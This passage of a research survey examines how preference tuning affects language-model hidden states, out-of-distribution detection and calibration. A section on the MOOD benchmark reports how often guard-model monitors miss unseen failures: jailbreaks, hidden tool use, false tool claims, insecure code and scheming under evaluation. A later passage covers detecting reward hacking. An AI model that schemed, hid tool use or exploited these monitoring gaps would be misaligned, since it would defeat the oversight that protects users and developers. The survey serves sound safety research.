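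Another experiment kept only the four main directions of the tuned model's hidden states at layer 9, and patching these had almost the same effect as patching the full states (161.6 versus 160.3). Whether this means preferences occupy a small subspace depends on how much of the variance those directions hold. The result would be striking if they held about 15%, as stated in the paper's text, but the table lists a variance ratio of 0.986. If the four directions hold 98.6% of the variance, the reduced patch is nearly the same as the full one, so we would expect a similar effect.

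The paper's text describes the tuned model as supervised fine-tuned, but a figure labels it as DPO. As with *SPINAL*, the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference tuning.

Steering experiments give some further evidence that the change is concentrated in middle layers. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) added a vector to the hidden states at one layer to shift a model's answers towards a user's preferences. In three models with 28, 32 and 36 layers, this worked best at around layer 16. However, the layer where steering works best may not be the layer that preference tuning changed most.

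### Late differences without collapse

Three ordinary properties of language models can make the late layers look most affected.

**Differences accumulate.** Each layer adds an update to the hidden state it receives. Let $\delta_\ell$ be the difference between the tuned and untuned models' hidden states at layer $\ell$, and $\Delta g_\ell$ the difference between the updates that the layer adds. Then

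$$\delta_{\ell+1}=\delta_\ell+\Delta g_\ell.$$

Suppose $\Delta g_\ell$ has length 1 at every layer and its directions at different layers are unrelated. The models are then about 2.8 apart after eight layers and 5.7 apart after 32. The difference is largest at the end even though every layer contributes equally.

Chen and colleagues observed something like this in an earlier set of runs. They measured one minus the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the original and tuned models. This difference began to rise in the middle of the network and continued into later layers. They measured it in models with adapters in all layers and in models with adapters only in the middle layers. In the second group, the late layers have the same weights as in the original model, so any difference in their hidden states must come from earlier layers.

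In Tülu 3, the clusters became more alike again after layer 22, so an accumulation of differences doesn't explain every result.

Hidden states generally get longer with depth as layers add to them, which inflates any measure that depends on scale. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.94 are about 3.5 apart if each has length 10, and about 12 apart if each has length 35. This may partly explain why distance rose steeply in the SFT comparison while cosine similarity fell only modestly.

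Torsion is even more sensitive to scale, because its formula multiplies the hidden states of two layers. Doubling all the hidden states quadruples torsion. Saha and colleagues project the hidden states onto 64 principal components, but this does not remove differences in length between layers. Their reported values are all close to 1, so the calculation may include a normalisation that the formula leaves out. If it doesn't, the late peaks in OLMo and Tülu could partly reflect longer hidden states.

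Some measures apply the unembedding matrix to every layer, as in the logit lens. Training fits that matrix to the last layer, so it can miss differences that earlier layers store in another form. Suppose the matrix uses only the first coordinate of a hidden state. At layer 10, the untuned model's state is $(1,0)$ and the tuned model's is $(1,1)$, so their predictions are identical. If layer 25 adds the second coordinate to the first, the states become $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$, and the predictions differ. The difference seems to arise at layer 25, although that layer performs the same operation in both models.

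This affects the transport part of the *SPINAL* score. Saha and colleagues also use such a readout for some of their measurements, but not for torsion, so the readout can't explain their peak layers.

The table shows how far each study rules out these explanations. The last two explanations don't apply to studies that evaluate a layer by the model's loss or answers.

| Work | What it tests | Accumulation | Longer hidden states | Unembedding readout |
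|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Where models differ | Not ruled out | Ruled out for the spectrum | Not ruled out for transport |
| Saha and colleagues | Where models differ | Not ruled out | Not ruled out by the formula | Ruled out for torsion |
| Specht and colleagues | Where models differ | Not ruled out | Ruled out by scaling to equal length | Ruled out |
| *Alignment is Localized* | Where transferred states change predictions | Not ruled out | Does not apply to patching | Does not apply |
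| Zhu and colleagues | Where training is enough | Ruled out by freezing layers | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Chen and colleagues | Where training is enough, and which adapters the model relies on | Ruled out by restricting or removing adapters | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The studies with the best controls for accumulation suggest that the change is concentrated in early or middle layers, but they don't rule out contraction in late layers. If a change in the middle layers makes the hidden states for two prompts more alike, the late layers will receive more similar inputs even if they are frozen, and their hidden states may contract. Any lost distinction between the prompts would harm next-token prediction as much as if the late layers had caused the loss.

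Where the change starts matters more for an outside detector, which can read earlier layers. Specht and colleagues found that DPO left the clusters in Tülu 3's early layers largely unchanged, so a detector that reads those layers might work about as well after preference tuning as before. But their measurements used ordinary Wikipedia text, so they don't show whether the early layers separate unfamiliar prompts from familiar ones in the first place.

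## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from activations and likelihoods after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model can make unfamiliar inputs easier or harder to detect from its hidden states, depending on the kind of input. In experiments since 2023, new topics within a familiar kind of text became easier to detect after fine-tuning, while entirely different kinds of text sometimes became harder. Almost all of these experiments used classification training or SFT. No published study appears to have compared the same detector across the base, SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints of a single model, so we can only infer the effect of preference tuning from other kinds of training.

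### New kinds of text and new topics

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small 2019 model that analyses text but does not generate it, to classify texts on several datasets. For example, it had to sort posts from 20 online discussion groups by topic. They then fitted a Mahalanobis detector to the familiar texts, once with the fine-tuned model's hidden states and once with the untuned model's.

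One set of unfamiliar texts was RTE, a collection of short passages for testing logical inference. When the detector accepted 95% of the discussion posts, it accepted none of the RTE passages using the untuned model and 24.8% using the best fine-tuned version. But the untuned model did worst when the familiar and unfamiliar texts were news items from different categories. The table gives the share of unfamiliar texts accepted as familiar, and its fine-tuned model was trained with the ordinary classification loss.

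| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Untuned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion posts | RTE passages | 0% | 28.5% |
| Full film reviews | Single sentences from film reviews | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| News items in some categories | News items in other categories | 93.9% | 46.7% |

Uppaal and colleagues explain both results by how the model groups texts. Untuned RoBERTa puts all texts of one kind into a single tight cluster. Texts of another kind fall outside it, but texts of the same kind on a new topic fall inside. Fine-tuning splits the cluster into one per class, which separates new topics better. It also pulls other kinds of text toward the existing classes, leaving them in the gaps between clusters and closer to the familiar texts than before.

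Their measurements complicate the idea that contraction harms detection. On the discussion posts, one pass of fine-tuning raised the average angle between class means from 1.5 to 91 degrees, and the average angle between a post and its own class mean from 4.3 to 19.6 degrees. The classes became much tighter relative to the distances between them, as in neural collapse, but the hidden states as a whole spread out. Detection of RTE passages therefore got worse as the hidden states spread out. It continued to decline with further training, and with one of the three training methods, AUROC fell from 95.5% after one pass over the data to 91.9% after ten.

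The untuned model's perfect score may partly reflect surface features such as length or format, since the discussion posts are much longer than the RTE passages and full reviews are longer than single sentences.

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) ran similar tests on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Without tuning, a Mahalanobis detector distinguished different kinds of text with an AUROC of at least 99% at every size. New topics were again harder to detect. When half of the request types in a banking dataset were familiar, the detector had to notice the other half, so it might have to tell a question about a balance from a request for a transfer. The table gives its AUROC for banking and travel requests.

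| Model | Banking | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, untuned | 89.6% | 89.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 95.8% | 98.0% |
| LLaMA-65B, untuned | 95.1% | 95.9% |

Fine-tuning the small model helped slightly more than switching to a model nine times the size. It also did little harm to performance on different kinds of text, where AUROC stayed above 99%.

The type of fine-tuning may explain why LLaMA kept the detection ability that RoBERTa partly lost. Liu, Zhan and colleagues trained LLaMA to write the name of the correct class, a narrow form of SFT that they call generative fine-tuning. In a separate test on film-review sentences, they compared it with discriminative fine-tuning, which replaces the unembedding matrix with a classifier. Detection stayed more stable with generative fine-tuning. The comparison covers only one familiar dataset, but it suggests that results from classifiers may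 exaggerate the harm from SFT.

The two models' geometries also differed before any tuning. The average cosine similarity between hidden states was above 0.99 in a large version of RoBERTa and about 0.5 in LLaMA-7B, so LLaMA's hidden states pointed in a much wider range of directions.

Both studies fine-tuned the model on the same data that the detector treated as familiar. An assistant's preference data covers a wide range of requests, but a company might add a detector that treats only its own customers' questions as familiar. Preference tuning would then not specifically train the model to separate those questions from others.

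### Comparing the likelihoods of two models

A detector can also use the probabilities that a model gives to a text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare the probabilities from a model before and after fine-tuning:

$$S(x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}.$$

Fine-tuning on legal documents makes legal text more probable, so a contract gets a low score. A recipe gains less probability or loses some, so its higher score marks it as unfamiliar.

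The ratio corrects for features, such as length, that make a text probable or improbable under both models. A long text has a lower total probability than a short one. In a test with Llama 2 7B that used discussion posts as the familiar data and film-review sentences as the unfamiliar data, likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.8%, meaning it almost always ranked the unfamiliar sentences as more familiar than the posts. The ratio had an AUROC of 100%.

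However, the ratio can also cancel useful information. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings, to which both models assign low probability. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B only on legitimate messages, likelihood alone detected spam with an AUROC of 96.0%, compared with 86.6% for the ratio. On a collection of emails, the ratio did better, with 99.1% compared with 72.1% for likelihood alone.

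Short questions were a harder test. One experiment used MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 tuned to solve mathematics problems, and tried to distinguish competition problems from general reading-comprehension questions. The ratio had an AUROC of only 21% when applied to the question. It reached 74% when applied to the model's answer given the question, partly because the model gives strange answers outside its field. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated a percentage of the states and answered 30. But with a model tuned for law, the same version of the ratio had an AUROC of 39%, while scoring the answer without the question gave 91%, so a developer would have to know in advance which version to use.

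All these models learned from examples of the text or answers they should produce. The ratio would have a different meaning after DPO. If the reference model serves as the base, $S$ for a response is $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the probability ratio in the DPO loss. DPO changes $\rho$ according to which response people preferred, not how familiar the response is.

For example, DPO can lower its loss by reducing the log-probability of a preferred response by 1 and that of the rejected response by 6, which gives them $\log S$ values of 1 and 6. An unrelated response whose probability stays the same has a $\log S$ of 0, so the detector would rate it as more familiar than both training responses. The DPO loss also scores only responses, so it doesn't directly train the model to make familiar prompts more probable. This is an inference from the formulas, since Zhang and colleagues did not test preference-tuned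 models.

Later training can also weaken a likelihood signal that an earlier stage created. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) concerns the reverse task of recognising test questions that a model has already seen. After SFT on test questions, detectors could identify them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training on other data with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, then steadily reduced detection, and several likelihood-based scores were close to chance after 156 steps. The study did not test DPO.

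### Unseen alignment failures

The tests so far used unfamiliar topics and kinds of text. Feng and colleagues' benchmark, Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), is closer to the safety concern because its unfamiliar conversations contain harmful behaviour that the monitor was not trained on.

Existing guard models have learned from large safety datasets, so it is hard to know which failures are new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own from pretrained models, on about 85,000 conversations with labels for safe and unsafe. The prompts came from Anthropic-HH. This restricted training set leaves out seven kinds of failure, which then serve as tests:

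- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training;
- false claims that a tool exists or that a failed tool call succeeded;
- tool use that the assistant hides from the user;
- insecure code;
- scheming, in which the assistant notices that it may be under evaluation and plans for a harmful outcome later;
- extreme sycophancy;
- attempts to control the user.

They used a language model to check a sample of conversations for leaks. It usually flagged the relevant property in under 1% of the training conversations, and most of those flags were errors.

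Each monitor gives a conversation a score, and the threshold allows it to flag 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind. Recall is the share of unsafe conversations that it flags at this threshold. To combine a guard model with a detector, Feng and colleagues add the scores:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

They choose the largest $\lambda$ that does not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so the unseen failures do not influence the choice.

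The table gives recall for a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B, alone and with a Mahalanobis detector. The detector uses the last token's activations from either the original pretrained model or the guard model.

| Test set | Guard model alone | With pretrained activations | With the guard's own activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 50.0% | 64.7% |
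| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 1.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 37.3% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 83.8% | 87.8% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 39.4% | 44.8% |
| Average of the seven unseen failures | 31.3% | 32.1% | 38.1% |

The published averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which makes recall look higher than it is for unseen failures. The guard model catches less than a third of the unseen failures. Excluding the familiar conversations from the average also raises the detector's benefit from 6.0 points to 6.8.

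Adding the detector raised average recall for all six pretrained models in the study, by between 2.6 and 7.6 points. The size of the benefit depends on how many false alarms the developer accepts. For Gemma 2 9B, it was 1.2 points at a false positive rate of 0.5% and 12.2 points at a rate of 2%. (The table with these results gives the combination's recall at 1% as 43.1% instead of 44.8%, so small differences may not be reliable.)

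Feng and colleagues also trained a separate language model on safe conversations and detected unusual conversations by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable their tokens are on average under that model. With this detector, the guard model's average recall was 43.1%, and with both detectors it was 45.7%. Perplexity helped most with jailbreaks, raising recall from 46.3% to 61.1%. It also helped with sycophancy, where much of the reply is unusual flattery, but not with deception about tools, where too few tokens are out of place to raise the average much.

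Feng and colleagues tested whether more varied safety training could make a separate detector unnecessary. They added some of the unseen failures to the guard model's training data. They then compared one guard model trained on six kinds of failure with a set of guard models each trained on one kind, and measured how much of the remaining kind each approach caught. With Gemma 2 2B, the single model caught 70% of the scheming conversations, compared with 36% for the set, but it caught 43% of the sycophancy, compared with 50% for the set. These mixed results on OOD generalisation suggest that variety alone is not a dependable substitute for detection.

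### What training did to the MOOD detector

Classification training made the Mahalanobis detector more useful. A detector using pretrained activations added almost nothing to the guard model, but one using the guard's own activations improved recall on every unseen failure. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always make detectors worse.

However, the improvement depends on which tokens' activations the detector uses. When it used the mean activation across all tokens, the published average was 39.3% for both the pretrained model and the guard model. Feng and colleagues attribute the last token's advantage to the training setup, in which the classifier uses that token's activations. An ordinary language model has no such classifier. Preference tuning trains the predictions at every token of a response, so it may not concentrate safety information at a single token.

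Some of the improvement may also come from recognising harm rather than novelty. Training pushes safe and unsafe conversations apart at the last token, and the detector measures distance from safe ones. An unsafe conversation can therefore score high just because it resembles other unsafe conversations. The published results do not separate these two effects.

The detector also responds to novelty, since it flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations. Adding 20 of them to its familiar data cut this to 7.6% without lowering average recall. Before that correction, the same combination flagged the harmless change of language far more reliably than harmful changes of behaviour, catching only 8.5% of the conversations with hidden tool use and 1.8% of those with insecure code.

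Feng and colleagues nevertheless suspect that training removed some useful distinctions. They plotted the activations of a guard model based on Qwen2.5-32B along the main directions of variance. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations fell along the same line, and the detector gave a smaller relative improvement on these. Feng and colleagues argue that a model can "collapse distinctions that are not relevant within the model's training set", which would be feature collapse.

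The Gemma results do not support the idea that training caused an overall loss. On all seven failures, the detector did worse with the pretrained model's activations than with those from after training. If training had erased important distinctions, the detector should have done better with the pretrained activations on at least some failures. But the pretrained model could hold such distinctions in earlier layers or at other tokens, where this detector would miss them.

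The plot is also weak evidence of feature collapse. It shows the directions in which activations vary most, while the Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to the directions in which familiar data varies least. Two groups that overlap in the plot could still be far apart by that measure.

### Reward models under shift

Reward models learn from comparisons between responses, so their training is closer to preference tuning than a guard model's is. OOD detection is also particularly important for them because, as RLHF changes a language model, its responses drift away from those the reward model learned from. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this drift can make the reward model's scores miscalibrated or easier to exploit.

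In early work on the problem, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a small reward model on pairs of summaries. The familiar data was in English, and they created unfamiliar data by translating the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. To detect the change, they used an energy score based on the two rewards:

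$$E=-\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}\big).$$

Higher rewards give a lower energy, which they treat as a sign of familiarity.

| Translated text | Reward model's accuracy | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 63.1% |
| Summaries | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Both | 64.4% | 77.1% |

Changes to the summaries reduced accuracy more than changes to the prompts did, and they were easier for the detector to identify. Even so, the detector was weak, given that a change of language is obvious to a reader.

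The preference loss may be part of the reason. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, while the energy score depends on their level. Rewards of 5 and 3 give an energy of −5.13, and rewards of −1 and −3 give 0.87. Both pairs differ by 2 and so have the same loss, which means training on comparisons does not require familiar prompts to have low energy.

Other work uses detection to improve preference training. *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, by Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues, uses an energy-based score to find examples that the reward model may misjudge, then collects new feedback on them. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures the Mahalanobis distance between responses from an RLHF model and those from its SFT version in a reward model's hidden space. It does this to detect reward hacking,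 in which a model earns high rewards without giving better answers.

Distance from familiar data is not always a good guide to a reward model's reliability. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), DPO models trained with a larger $\beta$ produced responses closer to the reward model's training data, but the uncertainty of a group of reward models still rose with $\beta$. The paper suggests that low variety among the responses contributes to this rise.

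None of these studies compares detection of unfamiliar inputs in the same model before and after preference tuning. They show that detectors can extract some information from a preference-tuned model, but not whether the tuning made that information easier or harder to use.

### Base models and finished assistants

The closest comparison for language models is between base models and their instruction-tuned releases. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, fitted a detector to 200 ordinary prompts. It finds the direction in which their activations vary most, measures the angle between each new prompt's activation and that direction, and flags prompts whose angle is unusually large or small. The test set contained 520 harmful prompts and another 520 ordinary ones. The false-alarm column gives the share of ordinary prompts flagged when the detector catches 90% of the harmful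 ones, calculated from the published precision.

| Model | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, base | 96.4% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, instruction-tuned | 95.0% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base | 95.9% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction-tuned | 94.2% | 13% |

Detection got slightly worse in both families, as the collapse account predicts. But the results have no error bars, and the comparison doesn't separate preference tuning from the other post-training stages. Harmful prompts may also be familiar to an instruction-tuned model, since refusal training includes many of them. Their angles varied about a tenth as much as those of ordinary prompts, even in the base models, so the detector may be responding partly to a uniform writing style.

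Llorente-Saguer also tested versions of the instruction-tuned models that could no longer refuse because the direction associated with refusal had been removed from their weights. AUROC changed by less than half a point. A detector can therefore identify a harmful prompt even when the model can no longer refuse it.

Scores developed for image classifiers also retain some value after post-training. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) adapted Liu and Qin's score for closeness to the weight vector to detect wrong answers to commonsense questions from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Averaged over each answer's tokens, the score had an AUROC of 66.1%, compared with 63.2% for perplexity. A score based on the distance to the point where another token would become the most likely reached 69.2%. These results do not measure recognition of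 unfamiliar inputs, because a model can also answer a familiar question wrongly.

Two studies examine training stages separately, but neither tests detection of unfamiliar inputs. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, a probe recovered information from the context about equally well before and after DPO. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used Tülu 3's checkpoints as starting points for reward models. Post-training as a whole improved the reward models, but the stages after SFT made them worse in every category. DPO may preserve some information but make the model a worse starting point for another task.

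The table sets out which kind of training each detection study used.

| Work | Network the detector uses | Training | Effect of training on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uppaal and colleagues | RoBERTa | Classification | Worse for new kinds of text, better for new topics |
| Liu, Zhan and colleagues | LLaMA | SFT on class names | Little change for new kinds of text, better for new topics |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 and Mistral | Supervised fine-tuning on familiar text or tasks | Not comparable, as the detector needs both models |
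| Feng and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Safety classification | Better at the last token |
| LeVine and colleagues | Reward model | Preference comparisons | Not measured |
| Llorente-Saguer | Qwen | All post-training stages together | Slightly worse for harmful prompts |

Tülu 3's public SFT and DPO checkpoints would allow the missing comparison. A researcher could fit a Mahalanobis detector to each checkpoint on the same familiar conversations, re-estimating the mean and covariance each time. Testing several layers and token positions would show whether any loss is confined to the final hidden state. The unfamiliar conversations would have to be new to both checkpoints, which researchers can check because the training data is also public. Including the base model would be harder, because it has been trained on little text in the chat format and even routine conversations may be unusual for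 it.

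## Whether preference-tuned models themselves respond to unfamiliar inputs with doubt

Preference-tuned models often give wrong answers about obscure facts with near certainty, but some also decline more unanswerable questions than they did before preference tuning. In one family of models, DPO increased both the confident errors and the refusals. Experiments on the internals of a few models suggest that these models still encode whether a name is familiar, and that post-training leads them to use this information, though unreliably.

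An outside detector only has to detect the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but a model that responds with doubt must act on it by hedging, asking a question or declining to answer. Two questions with the same final hidden state would get the same response, so if a model expresses doubt selectively, the distinction must have reached its last layer. A model may answer confidently even when its last layer retains the distinction.

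### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, researchers sort $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The first group's accuracy is 75%, which is 0.15 below its confidence, and the second group's accuracy matches its confidence. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the answers gives an ECE of $0.6\times0.15+0.4\times0=0.09$.

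A model's ECE doesn't show whether it recognises unfamiliar questions. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Conversely, suppose a calibrated model chooses between two options, with 60% confidence on half of the questions and 90% on the rest. Doubling its token scores raises these confidence levels to 69% and 99% and its ECE from zero to 0.09, but the harder questions still get the lower confidence. AUROC measures this ordering, so it is best reported alongside ECE.

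In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but matched it much less well after post-training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to free-text answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, while instruction-tuned models were not.

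They attribute this to the pretraining loss. If a model were 70% confident on questions it answers correctly only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by moving some probability to other answers, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements. This requires the model to predict how it will answer before it starts. Base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step, which makes the final answer harder to predict. The weights were the same with and without the reasoning, so a model can become miscalibrated without any change to its training, including any compression by preference tuning.

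### Confident errors at each training stage

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers they gave with at least 95% confidence. They defined confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned version made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors.

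Part of the increase comes from the tuned models being confident more often, but their confident answers were also more likely to be wrong. By the published counts, 11 to 26% of the tuned models' confident answers were wrong, compared with about 3 to 4% for the base models. The errors were concentrated on fairly obscure subjects, as judged by visits to their Wikipedia pages, so they are directly relevant to unfamiliar inputs.

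Different tables list 38, 63 and 23 confident errors for the Llama 3.1 8B base model on the same questions. The tables also differ on whether instruction tuning raised or lowered its accuracy, but in all of them confident errors increased after tuning.

The chat format accounts for much of the increase. When Huang and colleagues gave tuned models a question without the chat format, 49% of the increase disappeared in Mistral-7B, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama 3 8B. They conclude that changes to the weights are the dominant cause, but these figures support that only for Mistral-7B, where 51% of the increase remained.

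A separate experiment tested the effect of DPO alone. The instruction-tuned Mistral-7B made 1,615 confident errors before further training. One pass of DPO over 3,000 preference pairs left the number almost unchanged, at 1,630, while eight passes raised it to 2,409 and cut accuracy from 47.6% to 43.8%. Heavy DPO can therefore make a model overconfident, though the small effect of a single pass was measured on a model that had already been through post-training.

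Huang and colleagues also used the logit lens to trace where confidence forms. In Mistral-7B, the top token's lead over the runner-up stayed near zero through roughly the first 85% of the layers, then rose steeply. Confident correct answers followed the same path, as did the base model's rare confident errors, so the measurement describes how confident predictions form in general and gives little support to a late-layer account. It also doesn't measure effective rank or clustering, and the logit lens can miss information in earlier layers.

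### Training objectives and repairs

Comparisons on matched data suggest that the training objective affects calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same questions with SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO. SFT gave well-calibrated confidence, and the other two made calibration worse. For mathematics and trivia questions, however, the rejected response in each DPO pair was an empty string. Those pairs reward any answer over none, so they may produce more overconfidence than ordinary preference data would.

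*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that GRPO improved accuracy more than SFT but left models overconfident, while SFT models were much better calibrated, even on unfamiliar data. The paper attributes the difference to the attempts sampled during reinforcement learning, which already give the final decision a very high probability, so training can reinforce only confident ones.

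These results seem to conflict with those from Tülu 3, where SFT alone quadrupled the number of confident errors, but differences in the SFT data may explain this. In the matched comparisons, SFT trained the models on correct answers to the kind of question they were tested on, so the loss penalised misplaced confidence on that task. Tülu's SFT used a broad mixture of conversations, which doesn't necessarily teach a model how often its factual answers are right.

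Several groups have tried to repair calibration:

- Huang and colleagues capped the DPO margin, so that a pair stops contributing to the gradient once the gap between its responses is large enough. The cap is lower for prompts where the reference model is uncertain. After eight passes, the capped version made 35% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO. After one pass, the difference was 2%.
- Slocum and colleagues found that their separate weight for entropy also reduced overconfidence on multiple-choice questions.
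- *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined reinforcement learning that rewards models for stating accurate confidence in words. It lowered ECE but also lowered AUROC, so the stated confidence was closer to the average accuracy but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Models tended to try only a few confidence values. A preliminary SFT stage that taught them to use a wider range improved both measures.
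- *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) works on four models tuned with RLHF or DPO, including a Tülu and an OLMo 2 model. It chose them because their calibration was notably poor, so they are not a representative sample of preference-tuned models.

The drop in AUROC is worrying for unfamiliar inputs, but a developer who looked only at ECE would miss it and think the model had become better at expressing doubt.

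### Declining to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain when a question has no definite answer. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or answers that have changed since training. A language model judges whether each response abstains, which includes expressing uncertainty, asking for clarification and pointing out the flaw in the question. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

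This study and the one by Huang and colleagues both tested the released checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, so their results can be compared. The first column shows confident errors as a share of all questions, and the second shows them as a share of all confident answers.

| Checkpoint | Confident errors, 8B | Share of confident answers that were wrong, 8B | Abstention recall, 8B | Abstention recall, 70B |
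|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.28% | 4% | 44% | 49% |
| After SFT | 1.16% | 8% | 43% | 57% |
| After DPO | 2.79% | 12% | 53% | 67% |
| After RLVR | 3.83% | 13% | 51% | 66% |

DPO more than doubled the number of confident errors, but it also raised abstention recall by ten percentage points in both model sizes. A general loss of awareness would not raise abstention recall.

The two tests differ in ways that help to explain this. Huang and colleagues asked for only the name of the answer, which leaves no room for hedging. Their questions also have answers, so the model has to detect a gap in its own knowledge, whereas on many AbstentionBench questions it has to detect a flaw in the question. The question of who will host the 2050 Olympics, for example, is unanswerable but not unfamiliar. The rise in abstention could also be partly stylistic. If preference tuning taught the model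 to add caveats or present several points of view, the judge would count more of its responses as abstentions, even if the model had become no better at detecting the problem.

The gain was also uneven. Post-training made Tülu abstain less often on questions with missing context, with a sharp drop during SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few such questions.

No published study appears to have measured effective rank and abstention on the same checkpoints. The nearest comparison is with Tülu 3.1, a later version of Tülu 3. Li and colleagues found that the effective rank of its final layer rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR. Tülu 3's confident errors increased in all three stages. If Tülu 3's effective rank followed the same pattern, compression of the last layer can't explain the increase in errors during SFT and DPO.

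Training for reasoning reduced abstention, and its effect was larger than that of RLVR in Tülu. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, which learned from a larger reasoning model, had an abstention recall of 46%, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The reasoning model s1.1 had 43%, compared with 71% for the Qwen model it was built on. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

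Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for the same gap in the activations of five reasoning models. They gave the models mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models did so only 17 to 54% of the time. A linear probe on the models' activations during reasoning distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones, with accuracy mostly above 80% by the end.

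That probe may have been detecting a conclusion the model had already written, such as a remark that a condition was missing, so it doesn't show that the model detected the problem when it first read the question. Its results still show that the models often had the information they needed to abstain. When Liu, Liu and colleagues monitored this signal and intervened to encourage abstention, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention rate rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only one percentage point. They did not compare models before and after preference tuning.

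Simply asking a model to express doubt can work badly. Huang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B Instruct to answer "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. The model then withdrew 34.8% of its confident correct answers but only 5.6% of its confident errors.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found an internal signal of unfamiliarity in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the base models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a small number of active directions called features, to look for features that respond to only one group.

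Some features responded almost exclusively to known names of all four types, and others to unknown ones. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the features that best separated known from unknown names appeared around layer 9, and the separation stayed roughly level in later layers. The features for unknown names also responded more often to the titles of 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, which makes it less likely that they detect only misspelled or odd-looking names.

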